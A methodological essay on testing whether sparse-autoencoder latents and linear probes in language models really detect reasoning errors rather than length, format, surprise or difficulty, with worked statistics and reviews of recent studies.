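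A within-problem comparison tests a feature only on problems that the model sometimes solves. Subhnil and colleagues collected wrong solutions from two models, and for each model, more than half were for problems that it had almost no chance of solving from the start. Within-problem comparisons leave out most of these solutions, so a feature that passes might still miss the errors a model makes on problems far beyond its ability.

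The comparison also requires attempts that differ at the point where the feature reads them. The addition probes of Sun and colleagues read the hidden state at the equals sign, so every attempt at the same sum produces the same score. If the model always writes its most likely digit, it also makes the same mistake every time. Then "the model is about to get this sum wrong" and "this sum is too hard for this model" are almost the same claim, and repeated attempts cannot separate them. The researcher has to compare different sums with the same length and pattern of carries. This controls for sources of difficulty that can be calculated from the question, but not for whatever else makes one sum harder than another for that model.

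## Separating error from length, format and wording

Right and wrong attempts at the same problem can still differ in length, format and wording, so a feature can pass a within-problem comparison by responding to these differences rather than to the error. The easiest check is a classifier that reads only the text. Test items designed to separate errors from these differences take longer to prepare but give clearer results. A systematic search for cases where the feature's label is wrong takes the most work.

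### Text baselines

The usual text baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF counts the words in each text, and often the pairs of neighbouring words, and gives more weight to those that few other texts contain. The logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, then learns which words predict the label. Kazei's rule is that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only insofar as it beats the strongest such baseline.

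If a baseline that uses only word counts separates wrong solutions from right ones as well as a feature does, the feature could have achieved its score without responding to any error, because word counts cannot be used to check arithmetic. This argument fails if the baseline can do the mathematics. A large language model might match the feature by finding the mistake, which would not count against the claim that the feature detects errors. The baseline should therefore be as strong as possible without being able to find the error. Whether Subhnil and colleagues' probe passed their test depended on the strength of the baseline.

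Nagilla and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own latents. They used a public pool of solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 "good reasoning" and 1,000 with at most 0.5 "bad reasoning". They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for these solutions.

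To measure how well the latents separated the two groups, they used the silhouette score. For each solution, a is the average distance to the other solutions in its own group and b is the average distance to those in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the two groups form tight clusters far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Across all 16,384 latents, the score was 0.005. The team then kept only the latents that individually separated the groups to some degree, and compressed their values into a simple map with UMAP, which keeps near neighbours close together. On this map, the score was 0.79.

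Nagilla and colleagues attribute the jump to selection. They picked the latents for separating these 2,000 solutions, then measured the separation on the same solutions. Some of that separation would probably disappear on new solutions, since even the best of 16,000 useless latents looks like a weak error feature. The remedy is to pick latents on one set of problems and score them on another. The same applies to any other choice, such as which layer to read. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training part of each split and uses the held-out part once, for the final score.

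The text baseline did well on the same solutions. The table gives its cross-validated AUROC, with different information removed.

| What the classifier sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All words | 0.84 |
| Words without digits | 0.85 |
| Words without digits or answer-formatting cues | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning block, boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

In a separate held-out test, the word classifier reached 0.75. The cues in the fourth row show whether a solution is complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, so this cue alone gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.99 − 0.69) / 2 = 0.65. All the good solutions closed their reasoning block, compared with 83% of the bad ones.

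Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation is mostly about completeness, but the table suggests that other differences mattered too, because the word classifier did almost as well without the cues that mark a finished answer. The figure of 0.70 is also uncertain, with a spread of ±0.20. The good solutions were much longer, at a median of 1,211 words against 453, and the team describes no matching by problem, so topic and difficulty may also have contributed. The latents could therefore have separated the groups without responding to any bad inferences.

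The team could run a sharper check by repeating the analysis on only the solutions that contain a boxed answer, about 990 good and 690 bad. They could also report the AUROC of a classifier trained on the latents. Without it, nobody can tell how much the latents add beyond the words, since a silhouette score and an AUROC are not on the same scale.

To test whether any autoencoder would have produced the clusters, the team repeated the analysis with one from Llama Scope, a public collection that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. None of its latents passed the selection threshold, and the 50 that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette of only 0.02 after the same UMAP compression. So UMAP does not produce the clusters by itself, and the silhouette of 0.79 depends on an autoencoder trained on the same solutions used to test it.

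As Nagilla and colleagues acknowledge, this control cannot show whether selecting solutions by reward mattered or just training on solutions of this kind, because the generic autoencoder had done neither. An autoencoder trained on unfiltered solutions from the same pool would distinguish the two explanations. A low silhouette is also weak evidence that information is missing, because thousands of irrelevant latents can dominate the distances between solutions.

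A baseline for single steps needs different inputs from one for whole solutions. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), which studies probes for a step's importance, lists useful inputs, including the step's relative position, its length in tokens, how many numbers and operators it contains, how similar it is to earlier steps and to the problem, and whether it uses certain stock phrases. Nearly all of these could also differ between valid and invalid steps.

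The baseline must also use the same text as the feature. *Why2Speak* compares a word classifier trained on the prompt with probes that predict whether a model will decide to intervene. The probes are only slightly better than the classifier before the model reasons, but much better afterwards. This is good evidence that the prompt alone does not determine the decision. But the later probes read hidden states influenced by the written reasoning, and a classifier given the same reasoning might have done as well.

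A probe that outperforms a word classifier may still be using information that is in the text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a probe on the hidden state after the first step predicts whether the whole solution will succeed, with an AUROC of 0.787 for one model and 0.686 for another. The paper subtracts the AUROC of a word classifier on the same step and treats a positive difference as evidence that the hidden states contain information the text lacks. But the difference shows only that the probe uses more than vocabulary. It would also be positive if the probe detected that the first step set up the wrong equation, a mistake any careful reader could see.

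### Matched and crossed items

A text baseline can show that the evidence for a feature is weak, but it cannot identify what the feature responds to. That requires items in which error varies while the other properties the feature might respond to stay fixed. The simplest example is a pair such as 347 + 285 = 632, which is correct, and 347 + 285 = 642, which is not. The two items have the same length, question and carries, but their answers differ in one digit, so a feature that responds to a 4 in the tens place of the answer would also separate them. Adding 357 + 285 = 642, which is correct, and 357 + 285 = 632, which is not, fixes this because each answer is then correct once and wrong once.

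| | = 632 | = 642 |
|---|---|---|
| 347 + 285 | correct | wrong |
| 357 + 285 | wrong | correct |

Every question and every answer now appears once in a correct sum and once in a wrong one, so a feature can distinguish correct sums from wrong ones only if it responds to the combination of question and answer.

Length needs similar treatment. The researcher can place the same right and wrong sums in short solutions and in long ones, which crosses error with length. Suppose a feature has these average activations:

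| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 1.2 |

An error adds 0.2 at either length, and length adds 0.8 whether or not there is an error. Now suppose that in ordinary data 90% of the wrong solutions are long, but only 10% of the correct ones. The wrong solutions then average 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.12, and the correct ones 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The gap is 0.84, more than four times the effect of error. In general,

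raw gap = effect of error + effect of length × difference in the share of long items

which here is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. About three quarters of the gap comes from length.

This feature responds to error, but "error detector" would be a poor label because a correct long solution (1.0) activates it far more than a wrong short one (0.4). The four averages can also show that a label is too broad. If an error added 0.4 in long solutions and nothing in short ones, the average effect would still be 0.2, but the evidence would support only a label such as "error in a long solution".

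Matching also reduces the number of items needed. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 across items, and activations for the two items in a pair correlate at 0.9 because the items share nearly all their text. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.22. About a dozen pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, whereas two unmatched groups would need nearly 100 items each.

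Researchers can also keep the existing data and subtract the effect of format statistically, which may be easier. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive problems, each kind from a different public dataset, and trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden states that told the three kinds apart with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to predict each hidden state from its dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on what remained was about 33.5% accurate, where chance is 33.3%.

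Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format, but their test could not show this, because each dataset contained exactly one kind of reasoning. Subtracting the effect of the dataset therefore also subtracted the average difference between the labels, which left a linear probe almost nothing to find. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had a perfect internal marker for deduction. The study does establish that the original 100% accuracy was uninterpretable. No regression can separate format from kind of reasoning when the two always occur together. That requires new items, such as deductive problems written in the format of each dataset.

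The same applies to error studies that take correct solutions from one source, such as a textbook, and wrong ones from another, such as a small model. It also applies to the choice of which errors to plant. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave every item within a template the same number of tokens, and every planted error replaced a two-digit number with another between 10 and 19. But when only one of the two printed numbers was wrong, the numbers always disagreed. A feature that appeared to detect these errors might therefore have detected only the mismatch, and only the 16-apples items could separate the two explanations. A complete design would also include correct solutions whose numbers differ.

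### Errors that are also surprising

Matching the length and the digits doesn't control for surprise. The surprise of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If a model gives the 3 in 632 a probability of 0.97 and the 4 in 642 a probability of 0.01, the correct digit has a surprise of 0.04 bits and the planted error 6.6 bits. Any feature that responds to unexpected text will therefore detect planted errors very well, as long as the model can do the arithmetic.

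Unlike planted errors, which tend to be surprising, a model's own errors can be less surprising than the correct answer. If a model always writes its most likely digit, any wrong digit it writes had a higher probability than the right one. A feature that tracks surprise could therefore pass every test with planted errors and still miss the model's own. Surprise may still partly track these errors, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. The researcher therefore has to compare right and wrong items that received similar probabilities, and should include both surprising and unsurprising items in each group.

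| | The model expects it | The model does not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 347 + 285 = 632 | 632 = 8 × 79, when nothing called for factors |
| False | a wrong total that the model itself rates most likely | 347 + 285 = 642 |

Unexpected but true statements are the most informative test of a feature found with planted errors. If the feature activates as strongly on 632 = 8 × 79 as on a wrong sum, "surprise" is the better label. If it does not activate on such true statements but does activate on wrong totals that the model predicts, surprise cannot explain its activation.

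There is evidence that some internal features pass a test of this kind, though it comes from simple facts, not reasoning steps. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to distinguish true answers from false ones. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt with several questions answered wrongly, under a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. The model then assigned a higher probability to a false answer to the next question than to the true one. On these items, a probe that tracked truth would have an AUROC near 1, while one that tracked likelihood would have an AUROC near 0.

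Among the existing probes, three scored 0.98 or more, two scored 0.72 and 0.79, and four fell between 0.40 and 0.64. The low-scoring probes cannot have tracked likelihood alone, since they would then have scored close to 0, but they did not reliably measure truth either. All the probes were linear, and they differed mainly in their training data. von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe, which scored 1.00. Its training data included questions where the model was instructed to answer falsely, so that the false answer received over 99% of the probability. A researcher who trains an error probe could similarly add high-probability errors and low-probability truths to the training data, whereas one who finds a latent in a finished dictionary can only test it.

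Linguists face a similar problem when they look for grammaticality in a model, because ungrammatical sentences also tend to be unlikely. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained on plausible sentences were slightly less accurate on implausible ones, where the signal was weaker but most of it remained. The same result for an error feature would be good evidence that surprise is not the main explanation, and the drop would measure the small contribution surprise does make.

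### The line that states the answer

Planted errors can also disturb the format of a solution. In a corruption study, researchers alter some steps of a written solution, have a model finish it or read off the answer, and treat a large drop in accuracy as a sign that those steps mattered. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, points out that solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of such a solution also corrupts that line.

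In Garcia's test, Qwen 2.5-3B mostly copied the answer from the last line of the solution. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the answer line was present, but by 4 points when Garcia replaced that line with a filler sentence and kept the rest of the reasoning.

In a crossed design, Garcia paired correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines, using 300 problems for each combination, and recorded how often the model gave the right answer.

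| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

As Garcia emphasises, the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, but the effect of the reasoning depends on whether the answer line is correct. Corrupting the reasoning lowered the score by only 5 points when the answer line was correct and by 38 points when it was wrong, so the model did use the steps to some extent. The larger Qwen3-8B gave similar results. The answer line's effect had nearly vanished at 32 billion parameters, where Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong answer line only 1% of the time.

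Removing the answer line had side effects. Garcia first replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, after which Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral filler mostly fixed this, but the model's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions was still only 27%, compared with 61% in the original format. On the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats, corrupting the end lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and 11 points without it. This supports the main result, but only for problems unaffected by the format change. Any edit to a solution can have side effects, so the clean items should receive the same edit without the error.

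The answer line does not always have a large effect. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that removing answer statements from written reasoning changed accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, by about half a percentage point. When the experimenters swapped in a wrong answer, the model followed it 6% to 8% of the time. The disagreement with Garcia's results is not very surprising, since the models, questions and formats all differ, but it means researchers have to check the answer line's effect in their own materials.

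Garcia measured models' answers, not internal features, but the result matters for features in two ways. If a researcher labels a planted error "harmful" when it changes the final answer, the labels will partly reflect where the answer line was. If a feature's score is an average or maximum over a whole solution, a wrong answer line that clashes with the steps could raise the score by itself. Researchers can avoid the second problem by measuring the feature at the altered step, before the answer line, because these models process text from left to right and the hidden state at a step cannot depend on anything later.

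### Trying to break the label

Matched items test only the rival explanations the researcher thought of. Another approach is to search for any text on which the label fails. Ma and Liang did this with latents that earlier methods would have called reasoning features. They compared texts containing written reasoning with ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's d. The average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in their main experiments, so these latents looked promising by the usual standard.

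They also give a mathematical reason to be suspicious of such latents. They write a hidden state during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a direction that all the reasoning texts share, such as the trace of a recurring word like "wait", and g is variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. A sparsity penalty of weight λ shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to zero. The shared component therefore keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The theorem states that the expected energy (squared size) that survives from the varied part is at most

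b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, so that the penalty removes 0.25 from each component. The shared component keeps 0.75 of its strength. If the variation covers 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, well below 0.25. Then u is 2.5, and at most 1.4% of the energy survives.

A sparse code keeps one strong, constant component and discards many weak, changing ones. If reasoning varies from text to text while certain words recur, the latents will tend to capture the words. Ma and Liang call the model simplified and use it only as motivation. It also assumes that reasoning texts share only a superficial cue. But v₁ does not have to be a word. If a language model had one stable direction for "this step is wrong", then by the same theorem a sparse autoencoder should keep it. The theorem therefore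 explains how latents can capture a cue instead of reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that error has no direction of its own.

In the first experiment, Ma and Liang found the tokens that activated each latent most and inserted three of them, or a few short phrases, into 64-token passages of ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this and kept the one with the largest effect. In the main experiments, 45% to 90% of the latents responded with a d of at least 0.2. Picking the best of eight attempts favours a positive result, but with 500 passages in each group, an effect of 0.2 is about three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce one.

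A threshold of 0.2 is low, however. Between 23% and 66% of the latents showed a large effect (0.8 or more), but only 1% to 8% did in two older Gemma 2 models. In one of the stronger cases, a layer of Gemma-3-12B, the inserted tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning.

The second experiment tested latents that had not responded to inserted words. Ma and Liang took up to 20 from each combination, 248 in all, and gave Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated each one. Gemini proposed what the latent might detect, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the latent, which counted if the activation exceeded half the highest value on the reasoning examples. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning, which counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that value. The search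 ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped once three of each kind had succeeded. None of the 248 latents was classified as a genuine reasoning feature.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One latent fired on a first-person plan for sharing bananas among friends, but not on the same division written without "I need to" and "I should". Other counterexamples are debatable. The same latent fired on a supposedly reasoning-free passage about assembling a bookshelf, but the passage describes using the position of the pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom, which many people would call reasoning.

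The criteria are also strict enough that a fairly good latent would usually fail a full search. A latent that responds correctly to 90% of the attacks of each kind has an 89% chance of failing at least three times in 50 attempts. But about 75% of the searches for which Ma and Liang report the number of rounds ended within two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind. The same latent would have only a 7% chance of failing three or more of ten attempts. Most of the latents in these short searches must therefore have been easy to fool, and the strict criteria probably do not explain the overall result.

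The main experiments lack a positive control, meaning a feature already known to be valid that goes through the same procedure. Without one, zero out of 248 could mean either that no latent tracks reasoning or that the procedure rejects everything. For arithmetic errors, a researcher can easily write a short program that outputs 1 wherever a text contains a false equation and 0 elsewhere, then treat its output as if it were a latent. If the language model's counterexamples appear to refute this program, the counterexamples or their labels are wrong. A second program that only counts carries should fail, which would confirm that the search can catch a bad feature.

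Ma and Liang also steered Gemma-3-12B by adding the direction of each of three top latents, at twice its highest observed activation. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On competition mathematics, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two of the latents and did not change for the third. Ma and Liang call the changes minimal in their abstract, but a loss of 24 percentage points is not minimal. However, steering this strong could damage a model's output in many ways, and Ma and Liang do not consider steering a reliable test of whether a latent encodes reasoning.

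*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several differently worded prompts, such as "Solve carefully" and "Think", all activated the same latent in Llama-3.1-8B, and argues that this latent reflects reasoning rather than formatting. The result shows that the latent does not depend on one fixed prompt. However, all of these prompts ask the model to reason, so the study did not test similar wording without reasoning, as Ma and Liang did. Stronger activation also did not go with higher accuracy, so the latent would not be an error detector even if it does reflect reasoning.

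These results don't show that error features are false. Ma and Liang looked for latents that separate reasoning from other text, and both right and wrong solutions are reasoning text. They also allow that reasoning may be spread over many latents. Their method can still be used to test error features. For an "arithmetic error" latent, the researcher would insert the tokens that activate it most strongly, along with words such as "wait" and "mistake", into correct solutions, and would rewrite wrong sums in other words and notations. The counterexamples would be easier to judge than in the original study, because a program can confirm which sums are wrong, while nobody has a program that recognises reasoning.

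### Whether a latent fires on new examples

A latent can pass all these tests and still miss most errors. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without labels. They collect 15 short passages that activate a latent, have a language model write ten new passages with the same properties, and calculate the latent's sensitivity, which is the share of the new passages that activate it.

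They applied the test to latents from a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. With only ten passages per latent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on five or fewer about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. The 23 fired too rarely for chance to explain their results if their true sensitivity were 0.8. On average, sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

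A latent might fail to activate on the new passages because they were poor imitations. Tian and colleagues therefore had people rate the passages without knowing their source. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Passages written for an unrelated latent all received low ratings, so the raters were paying attention. The search for counterexamples lacked positive and negative controls like these.

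High sensitivity does not confirm a label, because the new passages are modeled on the latent's original examples. If those examples are all long sums, a latent that detects length will score perfectly. Low sensitivity is more informative, since it shows that the latent covers only part of what its examples have in common. The "code error" latent of Templeton and colleagues may be an example, since they suspect that many other latents cover other kinds of bug.

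The test may also exclude the latents most relevant to reasoning errors. Tian and colleagues shortened each example to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and dropped latents that no longer fired reliably on the shortened text. This filter and a required minimum number of examples together removed 79% of the latents in the largest dictionary. Recognizing that a step is wrong often requires text from much earlier in the solution, so a latent that detects such errors would probably fail the filter. For arithmetic, the researcher can avoid both the filter and the language model by using a program to write complete solutions with known kinds of errors, then reporting how often the latent fires on each kind.

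## Agreement across training runs, methods and tasks

The tests so far examine one latent from one dictionary, or one trained probe. If a second training run produces no such latent, the "arithmetic error" label may describe an accident of the first run. This is a question of reliability, the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. A trained autoencoder always gives the same activations for the same text, so a meaningful repetition requires a new training run.

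### Why retraining changes the latents

Training starts from random weights, so a new run puts the latents in a different order, which is harmless because researchers can match them up again. The bigger problem is that different dictionaries can reconstruct the hidden states almost equally well. Suppose some of the hidden states vary evenly within a plane. Two perpendicular vectors can describe every point in the plane, but so can the same two vectors rotated by 30 degrees, and both pairs score nearly the same on the training objective.

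In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same hidden states of GPT-2, a small older model, changing only the starting weights. They compared latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of the runs.

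The latents that rarely reappeared fired less often, had little effect on reconstruction and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Yet as a group they covered much the same region of the hidden state in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. So a latent that disappears may have been one of several ways to divide up real information, though the team does not claim this explains every unstable latent.

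They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few latents reappeared across those runs, but their automatic descriptions could still score well. Retraining can therefore reveal that a latent is meaningless even when its description is plausible.

### What a dictionary correlation of 0.80 shows

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose a single number for how well two dictionaries agree. It pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

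agreement = (1/n) × max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the decoder vectors of paired latents and n is the number of pairs. Suppose two runs each produce three latents with these similarities.

| | Run 2, latent 1 | Run 2, latent 2 | Run 2, latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, latent 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Run 1, latent 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Run 1, latent 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

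Latent 3 of run 1 most resembles latent 2 of run 2, but the best overall pairing matches latent 2 of run 2 with latent 2 of run 1. The average agreement is (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.80. If the error label belongs to latent 3 of run 1, this average is very weak evidence of how well that latent matches across runs.

Song and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.80 on real hidden states from the small model Pythia-160M. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. This is good evidence that retrained dictionaries can agree much more than some researchers had feared. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had found only 30% of latents shared between runs in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. However, Song and colleagues picked the settings that gave the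 highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable agreement than to that of a typical dictionary.

Agreement also varied with how often a latent fired. The rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. About one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58. In samples of those pairs, a language model rated the two latents' descriptions as dissimilar, with average scores of 1.7 to 4.1 out of 10. A latent for wrong sums would probably be fairly rare in ordinary text, so its agreement may well be below average.

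The three studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than standard ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse. In the GPT-2 study, almost no ReLU latents were unstable, but the ReLU autoencoders also reconstructed the hidden states less well. The studies used different models, settings and definitions of agreement, so the type of autoencoder is a poor guide to whether a particular latent will reappear in another training run.

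The 0.80 figure also covers only decoder vectors, but an error label is a claim about when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore counts a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7. Such rules are hard to satisfy. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents matched strictly after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference, so good reconstruction is no evidence that individual latents are reliable.

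A researcher can check whether a labelled latent reappears across training runs by retraining the autoencoder several times, finding the latent's closest match in each new dictionary, and correlating the two latents' activations on the same solution steps. A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the reappearance rate. A latent that reappears in all five of five runs could still have a rate as low as 0.55, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The equivalent test for a probe is to train two copies on separate sets of problems and correlate their scores on a third set.

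None of this shows that the label is right. A latent that responds to the length of a sum could return in every run.

### How unreliability limits agreement

Reliability also has a numerical definition, as the share of a score's variance that isn't noise. If the noise in two measures is independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so if an error latent has a reliability of 0.6 and an error probe 0.8, their observed correlation can be at most √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69, even if they measure exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.60 would imply a true one of 0.60 / 0.69 = 0.87, which is strong agreement. Song and colleagues' 0.80 cannot be used in this formula because it is a similarity between vectors, not a correlation between scores.

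Noise also lowers unwanted correlations, so a very unreliable latent will correlate weakly with length and difficulty. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the latent measures something other than length or difficulty. Low correlations with rival properties count in a feature's favour only if the feature is reliable. The formula also fails when two measures share their noise, which can happen when a researcher trains both on the same few hundred solutions.

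### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ, and this agreement is called convergent evidence. They should also agree more than measures of different traits do, which is called discriminant evidence. Two scores can correlate simply because they share a method, so one method is not enough. For example, people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on questionnaires for different traits.

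Suppose a researcher measures both error (E) and difficulty (D) on the same solutions, using a latent (1) and a probe (2) for each property. The correlations are invented.

| | E1 | D1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 (difficulty, latent) | 0.65 | | |
| E2 (error, probe) | 0.35 | 0.50 | |
| D2 (difficulty, probe) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The difficulty measures pass because they correlate at 0.70 with each other, more than either does with any measure of error. The error measures correlate at 0.35 with each other, but each correlates more strongly with both difficulty measures, including the one obtained by the other method (0.50). Reported alone, the 0.35 might look like modest support for the label. Sharing a method raises the correlation between error and difficulty from 0.50 to 0.60 or 0.65, so method matters too, but a shared method cannot explain the 0.50.

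Correcting for unreliability does not support the label either. With the reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 from above, the corrected correlation between the error measures is 0.35 / 0.69 = 0.51. This is lower than the corrected correlations between error and difficulty across methods, which are at least 0.65 and 0.56 even if the difficulty measures contain no noise.

Some correlation between the error measures is expected, because hard problems produce more errors. A partial correlation shows what remains once difficulty is removed. The researcher predicts E1 from D1 and D2, predicts E2 in the same way, and correlates what the predictions leave over. The part of the 0.35 that difficulty accounts for is

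[0.65 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 − 0.70 × (0.65 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50)] / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.347

This leaves 0.003, or a partial correlation of about 0.005. Two valid error measures should both tend to be higher on wrong attempts than on right ones of equal difficulty, so their partial correlation should be clearly positive. There is no sign here that the two share anything except difficulty.

The matrix cannot show whether the latent or the probe is the faulty error measure. The calculation would also be misleading if the difficulty measures responded to mistakes, so they should be computed from the question alone. A latent and a probe are similar methods, since both use the same hidden states. A program that checks the arithmetic would be a better second method because it shares neither the hidden states nor the training data.

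### The same logic applied to 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. They ran 53 models on these benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped eight benchmarks because scores varied too little or there were formatting problems, then correlated the model rankings for each remaining pair. This is a looser version of Campbell and Fiske's design, because existing benchmarks don't combine every concept with every method.

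Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed weakly. Capability benchmarks agreed well, but about as well across concepts as within them, so the rankings gave little reason to treat "reasoning" and "knowledge" as separate concepts. Predictions of models' answers to individual questions gave similar results.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When the team distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, format had a coefficient of 0.53 and the effect of concept disappeared. Two interpretability features will probably also agree more if they come from the same hidden states or the same labelled solutions.

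Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks were mislabeled. For each benchmark, they calculated its average absolute correlation with benchmarks for a rival concept and subtracted its average absolute correlation with other benchmarks for its own concept. For accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, the difference was 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23), meaning it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that Maria and John both go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of bias or because it reasons badly. A test of excessive refusals clearly fitted its own label best.

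In the matrix above, the same statistic for the error latent is (0.65 + 0.50)/2 − 0.35 = 0.225 in favour of "difficulty". Using only the difficulty probe, which does not share the latent's method, still gives 0.15.

Desai and colleagues caution that a single general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks, and that their comparisons do not remove it. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so valid tests of reasoning and knowledge could rank models in nearly the same order. This also weakens the BBQ result, although the wording of the questions supports it independently. Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the main component that all the benchmarks share. Difficulty is a similar confounder for error features, so the partial correlation is more informative than the raw correlation of 0.35.

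### Detecting wrong steps from attribution graphs

Agreement between measures of one kind of error doesn't show whether a feature also detects other kinds. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues tested this directly in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, classifies a step by how the model computed it.

The method starts with transcoders. Each layer of a language model contains a feedforward network, which transforms the hidden state of one token at a time. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the feedforward network's output from the network's input rather than reconstruct its own input, so it can replace the network. Zhao and colleagues trained one for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with 131,072 latents, of which at most 128 are active on any token.

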